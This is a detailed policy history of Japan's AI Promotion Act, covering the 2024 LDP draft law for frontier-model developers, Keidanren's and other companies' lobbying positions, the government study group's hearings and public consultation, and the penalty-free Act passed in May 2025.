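# Keidanren and the making of Japan's AI Promotion Act, 2024 to 2026

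## The ruling party's 2024 draft law for frontier AI developers

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, contains no penalties, according to *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a newsletter on business and human rights from the law firm One Asia Lawyers. Fifteen months earlier, four lawyers and a professor working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had proposed binding duties for the developers of the most capable AI models, enforced by fines and possibly criminal penalties. Ministries, experts and industry held long discussions between the proposal and the Act's passage, in which Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, spoke for the country's large companies.

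### Keidanren and Japan's voluntary rules

Keidanren began in August 1946 as a body for rebuilding the postwar economy. In 2002 it merged with Nikkeiren, the employers' federation that dealt with labour relations. As of April 2026 it had 1,580 companies, 103 national industry associations and the regional economic organisations of all 47 prefectures as members. It usually works out a common position among these members and then takes it to the government through formal written proposals and direct contact with politicians and officials. Lingua Sinica's short profile, *Japan Business Federation*, describes it as Japan's most powerful business lobby.

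LobbyMap's *Japan Business Federation (Keidanren)*, an assessment of the federation's record on climate policy, observes that many Japanese companies leave their political work to trade associations. Keidanren has opposed regulated carbon taxes and stressed voluntary initiatives that it leads itself. Its position on climate does not settle its position on AI, but the main question about AI was also whether rules should be binding or voluntary.

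Hard law is legally binding. Soft law is guidance that companies follow voluntarily, such as a code of conduct or a technical standard. Co-regulation combines the two by having the state set in law what companies must achieve and letting industry work out how.

Until 2024 Japan relied on soft law for AI. A timeline by CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, runs from the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019 through a series of governance guidelines from the economy ministry. The Cabinet Office's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on how Japan might approach AI rules, gives the government's reasons for this preference. Officials hoped that AI would help make up for a shrinking workforce, expected legislation to lag behind the technology, and feared that detailed rules of conduct would hold back innovation. The Penal Code and the personal information law already applied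 to AI, and medical devices and self-driving cars that contained AI needed approval under the statutes for those products, but no law was aimed at large or high-risk AI models as such.

Japan pursued this approach abroad mainly through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced guiding principles for everyone involved with advanced AI and a code of conduct for the organisations that develop it. Both are voluntary, as the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Fact Sheet of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) shows. G7 leaders endorsed the package in December 2023. By May 2024, a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions had declared support for it, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024).

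The domestic counterpart was the AI Guidelines for Business. The communications and economy ministries published a draft in January 2024 and the first full version on 19 April. The Guidelines contain ten common principles, including safety, fairness, transparency and fair competition, and separate advice for companies that develop, provide or use AI. Under the Guidelines, companies working on advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima principles. There is no penalty in the Guidelines for companies that ignore them. The ministries revise the text as the technology changes, and published version 1.2 in March 2026.

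### Who wrote the draft law, and why

The LDP set up a project team on AI in January 2023 under Masaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives. A year later, volunteers from the team's working group wrote the "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI (tentative name)". The original text appears in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (roughly, "Working draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI") (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024). The document lists four lawyers, including Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. Its cover says only February 2024, but the project team later gave the date as 16 February.

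The draft is a nineteen-slide outline of a law, not a bill with articles, and it leaves questions for later on many of its points. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), an English summary from a Tokyo law firm, calls it a private proposal submitted to the project team. Press coverage made it sound closer to party policy. *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, a Reuters story by Sugiyama and Komiya from the same month, said that the LDP would propose a new law within the year, with penal rules for developers such as OpenAI.

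The case for the draft law began with AI rules in other countries. The EU had reached political agreement on its AI Act in December 2023, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. China's binding rules for generative AI services had been in force since August 2023. The United States was adding reporting duties to its AI companies' voluntary promises. By this account, Japan was the only one of the four still relying mainly on guidelines.

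The draft describes two ways this could go wrong. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers services in Japan built on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), and the Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security. In the second, a large American developer normally shares some information voluntarily, but after an incident it deals first with the American and European authorities, which have legal powers over it, and Japan learns what happened later and in less detail.

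Both scenarios are more about what the Japanese government would know than about any particular harm a model might do. This helps explain why the proposal emphasizes reporting and has no list of banned uses.

### Which models it covered

The law would have applied to developers of "specific AI foundation models", meaning foundation models (large models that others build services on) of a certain scale and purpose. Atsumi & Sakai's researchers thought the aim was to cover frontier models with a large effect on society and exclude small models and start-ups.

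The draft did not settle how to measure a model's scale and purpose. It suggested considering the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, and whether the model was for general use, but gave no figures. The Cabinet Office paper, written three months later, gives the foreign thresholds of the time in computing operations used for training, which were 10²⁵ for the stricter tier of the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ for the American reporting duty. It puts GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so a Japanese law would have covered GPT-4 if it used the European threshold but not the American one. Officials also doubted that a model's size would continue to reflect its ability, and wanted to consider its use as well.

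Tonomura and colleagues also left open how a developer would come under the law, listing two options. The state could designate developers itself, in which case it might need powers to investigate who was building what. Or developers could be required to notify the state first, and the law would then need a way to deal with companies that failed to do so. Tonomura and colleagues also did not decide whether to limit the law to models used in services offered in Japan, and they listed as a point for discussion whether regulating foundation model developers was necessary and acceptable at all.

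### The seven measures

A designated developer would have had to put in place systems for the following:

1. Safety testing, by the company itself and by outsiders, of AI in especially high-risk areas. The draft's example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
2. Sharing information about risks with other companies and with the government.
3. Investing in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the trained values that anyone would need in order to copy a model.
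4. Detection and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties.
5. A mechanism that tells users when generative AI is in use.
6. Publishing what the AI can do and where its limits lie.
7. Promoting research on the risks that AI poses to society.

The list comes from the voluntary commitments that the US government obtained from leading AI companies in 2023, and the draft prints the two side by side. It omits one of the eight American commitments, a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The fifth measure refers to generative AI in general, which is broader than the American companies' promise of ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

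The list added little for a company that had already made the American promises, but the company would have had to account for them to a Japanese authority. Developers that had not made those promises, including any Japanese ones large enough to qualify, would presumably have had more to do.

### Co-regulation, reports and penalties

The law would have stated the seven measures only in general terms. Individual companies or industry associations would then have written and published detailed standards and codes of conduct, specifying, for example, how large a red-teaming exercise should be or how often to hold one. Atsumi & Sakai's researchers said the draft left such details to the private sector because the technology changes quickly. The draft drew on the EU's AI Act, under which standards bodies turn general legal requirements into technical specifications, and on Japan's existing co-regulatory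 law on the transparency of large digital platforms.

This would have given business associations a formal part in setting the rules, rather than leaving the state to impose duties on industry by itself. The risk is that companies that write their own standards may write easy ones. The proposal left open whether other stakeholders should help draft the codes and whether private bodies should certify compliance. The Cabinet Office paper warned that regulators facing opaque technology might become captive to the companies they regulate. To prevent this, it proposed gathering specialists in a public body such as the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in February 2024.

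Developers would have reported regularly on their compliance, either to the government or to a third party such as the Institute. The government would have reviewed the reports, hearing from other interested parties if it chose, and published its assessment. It could have asked a developer to correct shortcomings. If a developer failed in its duties or an incident occurred, officials could have demanded further information and inspected the developer's premises.

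The draft's penalties were administrative fines and criminal punishment on the state's side, and withdrawal or suspension of any certificate on the private side. It left the amounts, and the cases that would justify criminal punishment, for later discussion. The slides are not quite consistent about what would trigger a penalty. The detailed slide on penalties lists breaches of the reporting duty and of government orders, as does an English account by Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute. The one-page summary at the end of the deck refers to breaches of "duties and orders", which could include failure to carry out any of the seven measures.

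### A year under the draft law

In a hypothetical case, the government has designated an American developer whose model runs inside services sold in Japan. In this example, "regularly" means once a year, though the draft does not set an interval.

Under the draft law, a company adopts a code of conduct early in the year. The code, written by the company or an industry association, turns the seven measures into concrete tasks. Before releasing a new model, the company has its own staff and an outside team test it in high-risk areas, which under the American commitments included biological and cyber misuse. It protects the model's weights, gives outsiders a way to report flaws, and makes sure users know they are dealing with generative AI. It publicly describes the model's abilities and limits, supports some research on social risks, and shares what it learns about dangers with the government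 and other companies. At the end of the year, it reports on this work to the government or the AI Safety Institute. Officials review the report and publish their view.

If the report describes weak testing, then under the narrower reading of the penalty clause, the government first asks the company for improvements and penalizes it only if it defies an order.

A company that sends no report has already broken a duty that carries a penalty. The government could demand the information, send inspectors, and impose a fine or seek criminal punishment, and a private certifier could suspend the company's certificate. It is less clear how well these measures would work against a company with no staff or servers in Japan. The Cabinet Office paper said that enforcement in cyberspace is difficult, and suggested that Japan might have to act where people provide or use the AI, not only where it is built.

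### The White Paper and the government's response

On 11 April 2024, the project team published its annual policy proposals, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024). BSA (2024), a software industry association, published its recommendations on the draft law the same day. The white paper includes the draft but gives it a smaller role. The team asked the government to develop "the minimum necessary legal framework" for AI models with extremely high risks, based on the concept of the proposed Basic Law. The key recommendations in the short English version do not list the seven measures or mention penalties, though that version reproduces an excerpt from the February slides.

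Below that level of risk, companies would continue to assess and reduce their own risks voluntarily, on the basis of the AI Guidelines for Business. On elections, the team wanted companies to make the same promises in Japan that large technology firms had made in the Munich Accord, an agreement against deceptive AI content. False information made with generative AI was a partial exception to this voluntary approach, since the team wanted a package of measures, possibly including new rules, by the end of the summer.

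The White Paper's subtitle promised to make Japan the "most AI-friendly country in the world", meaning the country that best understands AI and where research, development and deployment are easiest. Most of its recommendations serve that goal, covering computing power, data, support for start-ups and wider use of AI in public administration. A narrow law fitted this strategy because the White Paper treated safety as a condition of growth. People would use AI more readily if they trusted it, and wider use would in turn support development. The argument is reasonable, but it requires any binding rule to help the industry. A reader who doubted that reporting duties build trust could accept the whole strategy and still reject the law.

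The government considered whether to regulate AI developers but did not take up the LDP's draft. Officials had been studying AI rules since November 2023, partly because some people had told them that voluntary discipline might not reduce the risks enough. Their conclusions were in the Cabinet Office paper, which went to the AI Strategy Council, the government's expert panel on AI, on 22 May 2024. The paper never mentions the LDP proposal, but much of it is similar. It suggests considering whether Japan needs a law to supplement the Guidelines for developers of high-impact, high-risk models. If so, the law should set out the basics and leave the details to guidelines and standards that government and industry draw up together, with the Hiroshima principles as the starting point. The paper advises against regulating developers of low-risk AI.

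According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), the Council's members supported this direction. One member thought much of the likely criticism would come from people arguing about different things, because nobody had yet defined "high risk" or said which rules would suit it. Hideki Murai, the deputy chief cabinet secretary in charge of AI strategy, closed the meeting by promising to keep studying the matter and to hear from academics, businesses and users.

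On 19 July the Council agreed to create the AI Policy Study Group (AI seido kenkyukai) for this purpose, according to the Cabinet Office's *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). The group first met on 2 August, jointly with the Council. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) lists three of the five people who wrote the draft among those attending. Tonomura and Ikegai were members of the new group, and Okada was a member of the Council. It also lists a specialist from the electronics company NEC, who represented Keidanren.

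The minutes do not name the members who spoke. One member wanted restraint with new legislation but outlined a scheme close to the February draft. Under that scheme, the state would monitor developers, who would report regularly on their risk management and promptly on serious incidents. Another member warned that rules stricter than America's would remove the advantage of developing AI in Japan. A third also favoured restraint but had noticed that foreign companies changed the subject once they heard that the Guidelines carried no penalty.

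Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave the group four principles: combine safety with innovation, keep the rules flexible, stay in line with international guidelines, and ensure that the government bought and used AI properly. He left the group to discuss whether Japan needed a law. Its chair, the University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo, aimed to finish an interim report in the autumn.

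## What Keidanren and other business groups asked for, 2023 to early 2025

Keidanren told the government what it wanted from AI policy in *AI Utilization Strategy II*, dated 17 October 2023, four months before the LDP draft appeared. Most of the document is about using AI more. Its goal was an "AI-powered" society, in which people enjoy the benefits of AI in all areas while the country deals with the risks. Keidanren considered the question of whether to use AI settled. It asked for help in acquiring the specialised chips that AI developers were competing for, a large Japanese-language database, and retraining for workers. It also wanted a single command centre in government to set strategy from the top, rather than compile what each ministry was already doing.

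Keidanren accepted that AI uses affecting human life, human rights or the nature of society needed proper rules, but it did not want excessive restrictions on other uses. It saw law as only one means of governance, alongside norms, market principles and soft law, and thought the government should respect companies' voluntary efforts. It asked for a flexible system because the technology was changing quickly, but also for guidelines specific enough that companies could foresee what the government expected of them. These two requests are in tension because detailed guidance goes out of date sooner.

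Keidanren wanted to divide responsibility among developers, the service providers that build on other companies' models, and users. This suited a federation whose members were mostly providers and users. In a survey it ran in 2024, developers made up 27.1% of respondents, and providers and users made up 35.4% each.

It also wanted Japan's rules to stay consistent with those of other countries, but warned that some of them might restrict AI too much. It wanted Japan to have a say in how openly foreign AI companies and platforms operated, and to resist foreign governments that demanded data, algorithms or models from Japanese companies. A reporting duty like the one in the draft law would have helped Japan make foreign companies more open, but it might have made it harder for Japan to justify resisting other governments' demands.

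No Keidanren statement on the 2024 draft law has turned up, though it may have made one. The October strategy came too early to address the draft, and the published results of the 2024 survey do not mention it. On 16 April 2024, five days after the LDP's White Paper, Keidanren published a general industrial strategy for Japan. It called for thorough adoption of AI and robots and a thorough review of laws and regulations.

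### Business seats on the study group

The study group's founding paper from July 2024 lists fourteen members. Five came from companies or industry bodies: Keidanren, the Japan Deep Learning Association, the Software Association of Japan, Fujitsu and the telecoms company NTT. The rest were mainly academics and lawyers, with one member from an association of consumer advisers. The group met in private, and its minutes do not show which member said what.

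Miho Naganuma of NEC, who led the international strategy working group of Keidanren's digital economy committee, held the federation's seat. A December 2024 membership list also places Nobuhiro Endo, a Keidanren vice chair and special adviser to NEC, on the communications ministry's AI council, whose discussions contributed to revisions of Japan's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business.

According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the first meeting, one member spoke of achieving an "AI-Powered" society through rules that let developers, providers and users all benefit. Both the phrase and the argument appear in Keidanren's strategy, so the speaker was probably Naganuma.

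### The hearings of September 2024

On 10 September the group heard from two Japanese AI companies: ABEJA, which builds AI systems for business customers, and Preferred Networks, a start-up developing its own language model. Both opposed rules aimed at large models. The group's minutes, *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), summarise their arguments, and the slides of ABEJA's lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa, give his in more detail.

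Furukawa argued that the risk of an AI system depends on its use. A false statement is harmless in a film recommendation but not in a medical manual. He therefore wanted to rely on the existing laws for each field, such as those on equal opportunity in hiring, and wanted the government to state clearly that they also apply to AI. Shuhei Fujimura of Preferred Networks agreed, and questioned whether anything had happened in Japan that would justify a new law. He expected companies' fear for their reputations to drive unethical AI out of the market, and wanted legislation only where that failed.

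The medical example is a good reason to regulate uses, but it does not address the concern behind the draft law that the government would know little about a model's training data or security. A hospital can test how a model performs in its own work, but it cannot check how well the developer protects the model's weights.

When a member asked what existing law failed to cover, Fujimura said he knew of no concrete example. Another member later gave the example of driverless vehicles, which current rules were not designed for. A third said that laws for each field and a general AI law were not mutually exclusive, and that the issue was whether the laws for each field were enough. Others found the companies' preference for specific laws and soft law convincing.

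Both companies also thought model size was a poor basis for deciding which models to regulate. Furukawa predicted that developers would keep their models just under any threshold, and that a rule for large models would discourage work at the frontier. Fujimura said that the quality of training data was becoming more important than size. The draft law had not set a fixed size threshold, but these are good objections to having one.

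Two days later a much larger company defended thresholds. According to *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of the next hearing, Haruki Kojima of Microsoft Japan conceded that the amount of computing used in training might become a worse measure as small models improved. He still considered it workable because the United States and Europe used it and the companies running the computing infrastructure could see when a customer exceeded the threshold. He proposed requiring developers of very high-risk models to notify the government and infrastructure operators to obtain a licence. Microsoft runs such infrastructure itself, and licences could keep out smaller competitors. Even so, the American company was asking for stricter rules than the two Japanese companies would accept.

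Other large companies at that hearing were closer to ABEJA and Preferred Networks:

- Google wanted each sector's regulator to deal with the final uses of AI, and new rules only for gaps in existing law.
- Meta did not want the developer of a model to be liable for harm caused by companies further down the chain that misused it.
- NTT wanted to begin with soft law, collect cases of actual harm, and legislate on those.

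Fujimura's most direct objection to a frontier law was that foreign developers would not comply. He said such laws were largely about national security, and that foreign companies would not realistically give Japan that kind of information even if a statute required it. Kojima's proposal suggests that at least one American company would have accepted a duty to notify. The objection also applies to soft law, since a company willing to ignore a Japanese statute has even less reason to follow a Japanese guideline. But it does identify a real danger, because a law that Japan could enforce only at home would burden Japanese developers but not their foreign competitors.

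The last argument was about the cost and value of disclosure. Fujimura said that start-ups could not afford heavy reporting duties. Furukawa doubted that the information would be much use, because a model's score on test data is a poor guide to how it will perform for a particular customer, and few users could interpret the score. He also said that red teaming and watermarking had no agreed standards, that the know-how was mostly in large foreign companies, and that small subcontractors did much of the development work in Japan. He preferred a standard procedure for introducing AI safely, in which a company tries a system on a small scale and gradually extends it.

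One member asked whether it would still help to make developers of general-purpose AI disclose how they tested for safety. Furukawa replied that nobody could compare the results without common methods and data. The group's side accepted that pointless disclosure was a burden, and suggested that Japan take a larger part in international standards and prepare its own standard test data. Someone also commented that any duty would have to specify which company in a chain of subcontractors was responsible.

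The argument about cost is strong against a rule for every AI company, but weaker against the draft law because it would have applied only to models above a certain scale.

In his slides, though not in the minutes, Furukawa also asked for a law imposing reporting duties and giving the government powers of investigation, because he doubted that officials knew enough about the situation in Japan to discuss regulation. He objected to the state prescribing safety measures, but his view of the government's need for information was close to that of the people who drafted the law.

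### Keidanren's survey and the December meeting

Keidanren surveyed interested members from 30 August to 11 September 2024, mainly about Kishida's four principles. Naganuma presented the results to the study group on 26 December in *AI制度に関する基本的考え方* (roughly, "Basic thinking on AI rules", 2024). She did not say how many members had answered, and noted that the views were not necessarily Keidanren's formal position.

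The members wanted AI regulation to rely mainly on existing law and soft law, with new hard law only for risks that existing law and guidelines together could not cover. They proposed identifying high-risk areas industry by industry, and only then discussing whether each needed hard law. They wanted the government to set overall goals and leave detailed rules to industry. They also asked for a clear division of responsibility between developers and providers, certification of AI products and safety measures, and help for small companies. They wanted public procurement to support Japanese AI technology so that the country would depend less on foreign suppliers.

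The survey results include no duty to report to the government and no penalties, though leaving the details to industry resembles the co-regulation in the draft law.

The study group and the AI Strategy Council met jointly later the same day to discuss the draft of the Interim Report, the document on which the government would base its bill. The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), contain a remark that follows Naganuma's paper almost point by point. The speaker said that the draft reflected this thinking properly and praised its consideration for business. The speaker added that, when preparing the legislation, the government should listen to the businesses that develop, provide and use AI. Judging from the wording, the speaker was very likely Naganuma.

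Another member wanted strict laws against fraud that used AI. A second asked ministries to check whether companies using AI in recruitment were obeying existing law, and questioned whether Japanese companies followed the OECD's AI principles, which Japan had helped to write. A third said that combining existing laws with a new AI law was the best approach for now. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor, told his ministers to prepare a bill for early submission to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

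### The public consultation

The government invited comments on the draft report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. It received 4,557, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. The secretariat's summary, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), lists the organisations. NEC commented in its own name, but Keidanren is not on the list.

Many individuals thought existing law and guidelines were inadequate and asked for regulation with penalties. They wanted developers to disclose their training data, and they wanted compulsory watermarks or similar measures against deepfakes. Some complained that the experts and witnesses included too few people whose work AI companies used for training. The secretariat edited the comments and did not count how many supported each position. People who write to a consultation are not a representative sample of the public, so the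 comments show strong feeling among those who took part rather than majority opinion.

Companies and business associations mostly worried about the scope of government investigations, the cost of certification, unclear definitions, and rules that would differ from those abroad. Amazon, for example, wanted the government to set only basic principles on transparency and to ask for no more information than a specific risk required. BSA, the software industry association, opposed any requirement to disclose training data where this might reveal trade secrets or endanger privacy or security. Microsoft wanted any duty to report incidents to cover only confirmed accidents, not near misses.

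Not all organisations wanted lighter rules. The newspaper publishers' association asked for AI companies to be required to disclose training data, and the recording industry's association wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated content. Technology companies also disagreed with each other, sometimes on points that ABEJA and Preferred Networks had raised.

SoftBank, the telecoms company, wanted the same rules for foreign and domestic companies. It feared that some foreign companies would weigh the profits against the risk of penalties and move into legal grey areas, driving Japanese competitors out of the market. Fujitsu and the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business association, also wanted foreign companies covered. Preferred Networks, by contrast, had given the difficulty of binding foreign developers as a reason not to legislate.

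NTT Data, an IT services company, supported some compulsory disclosure from developers to providers, because providers need this information to explain their own services. It did not want the same rule between providers and users, and thought that reports to the government should stay voluntary unless serious harm had occurred or was likely. This position fits the interests of a company that builds services on models. Industry had no single view on disclosure because a duty that adds to developers' costs can make providers' work easier.

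JANE opposed penalties, which it expected to discourage research and innovation. It suggested that the law instead make the rules effective through "certain duties or responsibilities", but did not explain what would make a reluctant company comply.

JEITA, the electronics and IT industry association, also preferred existing law, but said any new law should concentrate on risks that existing law did not cover. It pointed to two risks for which the draft report's table listed no law: harmful interactions between people and AI, and the fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, might escape human control. Loss of control is a risk of models themselves more than of particular uses, so JEITA's position allowed for the kind of rule ABEJA had rejected.

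Companies also disagreed about certification. SoftBank wanted the government to move quickly on a scheme that would also consider whether a system suited Japanese culture and where its data was stored. JANE supported certification if it brought companies a benefit without too much work. Bengo4.com, an online legal services company, opposed certification altogether. Amazon said that the standards and professional auditors needed for independent audits did not yet exist, and BSA preferred companies to assess high-risk uses internally for the time being. Hitachi considered technical certification by third parties extremely difficult and suggested certifying companies' management systems instead. A scheme like SoftBank's would probably have favoured Japanese suppliers, but Japanese companies also disagreed with one another.

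### What the comments changed

At JEITA's suggestion, the secretariat added scientific discovery and support for human creativity to the benefits of AI described in the report. After Microsoft pointed out that the previous American executive order on AI had been revoked, the secretariat added the new one. It also added text on the importance of retraining and AI literacy.

Individuals who had asked for penalties did not get them. In response to their comments, the secretariat added examples of what government guidelines might contain, including steps to reduce inappropriate outputs and suitable transparency about training data. It also added recent cases in which the authorities had used existing law against the misuse of AI. On false information, it listed duties to tell people when a service uses AI and to label AI-generated content, but only as examples of possible measures.

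The revised table of risks includes the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which an individual had proposed as the relevant law for harmful interactions between people and AI. This addition filled one of the two gaps JEITA had identified. The secretariat's list of main changes does not mention the loss of control of AGI.

When the Council and the study group met again on 4 February 2025, the secretariat told them that the revisions did not change the substance of the report. The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), record one member, probably Naganuma, supporting the text "as the business world" and speaking again of "AI Powered" companies and society. Another member said that the state's duty to protect lives, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation. The members approved the report without objection, and Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and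 technology policy, said he aimed to submit an AI bill during the current Diet session.

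## From the Interim Report to the AI Promotion Act, February to June 2025

In the Interim Report (*中間とりまとめ*, 2025), the AI Strategy Council and the study group asked the government for a new law that was not aimed at the developers of frontier models. They wanted ministries to apply existing laws to AI first, and to make new legal rules only for problems that voluntary effort was unlikely to solve.

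They accepted that penalties make a rule easier to enforce. But a rule with penalties has to define clearly what it forbids, which takes time, and it may hold back the field it governs. They also thought Japanese companies were so careful about compliance that a new rule could deter them from research or services it did not forbid. In their view, a law without penalties could still have some effect by stating what companies had to do.

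The members proposed a larger role for the government. A central command would draw up a national strategy, and a law would set out its powers to ask ministries for help. The state would prepare a guideline in line with the Hiroshima AI Process and encourage companies to follow it voluntarily. It would also collect information about AI in use, particularly models that many people use every day, and investigate when AI caused serious harm or was likely to. It could then advise the companies involved and inform the public. All of this would require the companies' help, so the members wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies to cooperate.

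The members thought that exempting foreign companies from any duty would put Japanese ones at a disadvantage, and suggested dealing with foreign companies through their Japanese branches or representatives. Medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services would stay with the ministries that already regulated them. They also left it to the relevant ministries to consider what to do about the use of AI in cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

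Work on the bill had begun before the members finished the report, which was still a draft when Ishiba gave the instruction to prepare a bill on 26 December 2024. The minutes of that day's meeting record a fairly detailed plan for a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, a guideline that the government would press companies to follow, inquiries into malicious cases, and the collection of information from developers.

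Officials had started even earlier. A Japanese lawyer's website has copies of the papers they wrote for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before the cabinet approves them. The November 2024 paper already describes a law to promote AI research, development and use. Its table of contents has headings for basic measures, a strategy and a headquarters, but none for penalties. By December officials had added an outline of the law's principles and of the responsibilities of government, research bodies, companies and citizens.

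### The government's case for a law

The government gave two reasons for legislating, which were that Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI and that many of its people were uneasy about it. Its outline of the bill puts private investment in AI in Japan at about $0.7 billion in 2023, the twelfth-highest figure in the world. The American figure was about $67.2 billion. The outline also compares survey results from four countries:

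| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

The choice of countries makes the Japanese public look unusually keen on regulation. The last two rows come from a KPMG survey of 17 countries, in which Japan's 77% was around the middle, according to the Interim Report. However, Japan had the lowest share of respondents who thought current rules were enough.

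Officials treated public unease mainly as an obstacle to wider use. In their January 2025 paper for the Legislation Bureau, they cited a poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than worried about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it were more worried than hopeful. They concluded that Japan had to relieve these worries if it wanted more people to use AI. The poll does not show whether the worry or the lack of use came first, since people who were already worried may have stayed away from AI. It is also not evidence that a law without penalties would reassure them.

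### Passage through the Diet

The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025 and submitted it to the Diet, according to *AI新法を読み解く* ("Reading the new AI law") by Shinnosuke Fukuoka (2025), a lawyer who had been a member of the study group.

Committees in both houses attached non-binding resolutions asking the government to apply the law in certain ways. The lower house's Cabinet Committee adopted its resolution on 24 April. It made respect for human dignity a precondition for developing and using AI, and asked for research on alignment, or keeping AI in line with human ethics, values and aims. It also asked the government to consider the benefits of wider AI use as well as the risks, and to police deepfake pornography strictly, especially where it used images of children.

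The upper house committee's resolution of 27 May opens with the same points on dignity, alignment and benefits. *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (Nakayama, 2025), a conference paper on the Act by a Waseda University researcher, quotes two of the resolution's other requests. The committee asked the government, when dealing with companies, to protect their trade secrets and avoid demanding too much work or disclosure. It also asked the government to consider regulation that was stricter for greater risks if new risks appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

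The upper house passed the bill by a majority vote on 28 May, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). According to AI戦略会議's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), Kiuchi, the minister in charge, told the AI Strategy Council five days later that the Diet had mainly debated human-centred AI, innovation policy, the use of AI in national and local government, training, and risks such as deepfakes and discrimination. His list did not include frontier models. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on the headquarters and the national plan followed on 1 September.

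### What the Act says

The Act has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions. Officials modelled it on a 2014 law promoting health and medical research. Their January paper explains the draft article by article.

**Purpose and principles (Articles 1 to 3).** The Act's purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy. It defines AI broadly, but Fukuoka thought the definition mattered little in practice because the Act had no penalties. The principles are to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and make its AI industry more competitive, to plan policy from basic research to use, to ensure transparency, and to take a leading role in international cooperation. The transparency principle deals most directly with risk. The conduct officials had in mind included training a model to help amateurs write malware, and knowingly training one on a pirate website without taking steps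 to stop it copying existing works.

Under Article 7, businesses must try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The article covers any business that develops or provides AI products or services, or that wants to use AI in its work.

The wording is stronger than in the health law, under which companies need only endeavour to cooperate. The January draft also used the weaker "endeavour" wording for universities, other research bodies and citizens. Officials explained that businesses link research with society, so their role in spreading AI was especially important. Their explanation concerned promoting AI, and the paper does not connect the stronger wording with any need to obtain safety information from developers.

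Article 13 requires the state to prepare a guideline that follows the intent of international norms such as the Hiroshima principles. Officials saw no problem with making the guideline non-binding, because those norms did not require governments to impose binding rules on their citizens. Fukuoka thought the article gave a legal basis to guidance like the existing AI Guidelines for Business.

Under Article 16, the state collects information on trends in AI and analyses cases where improper development or use has infringed people's rights or interests. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Officials expected to use questionnaires, investigate individual cases, warn the public, and review existing rules where necessary. The study group had also wanted inquiries where serious harm was likely but had not yet happened. The January draft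 mentions only cases where an infringement has occurred, though its general reference to surveys and research could allow some earlier action.

Articles 18 to 28 cover the Basic Plan, a national AI plan, and the AI Strategic Headquarters, which drafts the plan for the cabinet to adopt and coordinates policy between ministries. The prime minister leads the Headquarters, and every other minister is a member. Officials wanted a new body because each existing one dealt only with research or only with the digital use of information, and the laws behind them did not cover national security. Under the January draft, the Headquarters can require ministries, local governments and public bodies to assist it, but can only ask others, including companies, for help.

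The review clause, Article 2 of the supplementary provisions, requires the government to review how the Act is working, taking account of international trends and other changes, and to act on the results if necessary. Officials intended the clause for risks that were not yet apparent, and expected the government to consider new legislation as part of a review. They mentioned international trends specifically so that Japan would not fall behind other countries. As Fukuoka noted, the clause sets no deadline, unlike the personal information law, which requires a review every three years.

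### A company that refuses to cooperate

Suppose a chatbot gives users' personal details to strangers. The government opens an inquiry under Article 16 and asks the developer how it tested the model, and the developer refuses to answer.

The developer has failed in its duty under Article 7, but the Act sets no fine for this and gives officials no power to order an answer or inspect the company's premises. They can advise the company to cooperate. Fukuoka thought they could also publish the names of malicious companies to protect the public, though a company that merely declined to answer might not count as malicious. If the leak broke the personal information law, the authorities could use their powers under that law, but there might be no other law the government could use if it only wanted to know how well the developer had tested its model for dangerous abilities.

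While officials were preparing the bill, Ishiba told the Diet that it would let the government begin with administrative guidance and take stronger measures if that failed, according to *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*, a paper for CSIS (Habuka, 2025). The Act provides for administrative guidance, but any stronger measures against a company would have to come mainly from other laws.

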